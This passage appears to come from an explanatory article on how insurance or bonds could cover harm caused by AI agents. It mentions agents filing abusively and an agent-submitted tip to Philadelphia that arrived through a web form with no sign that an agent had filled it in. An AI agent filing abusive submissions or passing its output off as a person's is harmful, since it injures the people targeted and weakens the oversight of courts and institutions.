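Insurance would be cheaper for the tenant. If one agent in 10,000 caused $50,000 of harm, coverage would cost $5 per agent, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. But insurers would need data on how often agents file abusively, and there is hardly any. Kahana believes liability for everything a chatbot writes would be practically uninsurable, whereas an insurer could check whether a developer had installed particular safeguards.

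A bond also works only if institutions turn away agents without one. A court could require proof of a bond before accepting an agent's filing, but it would first have to know that the filing came from an agent. The Philadelphia tip arrived through an ordinary web form, and nothing on it showed that an agent had filled it in.
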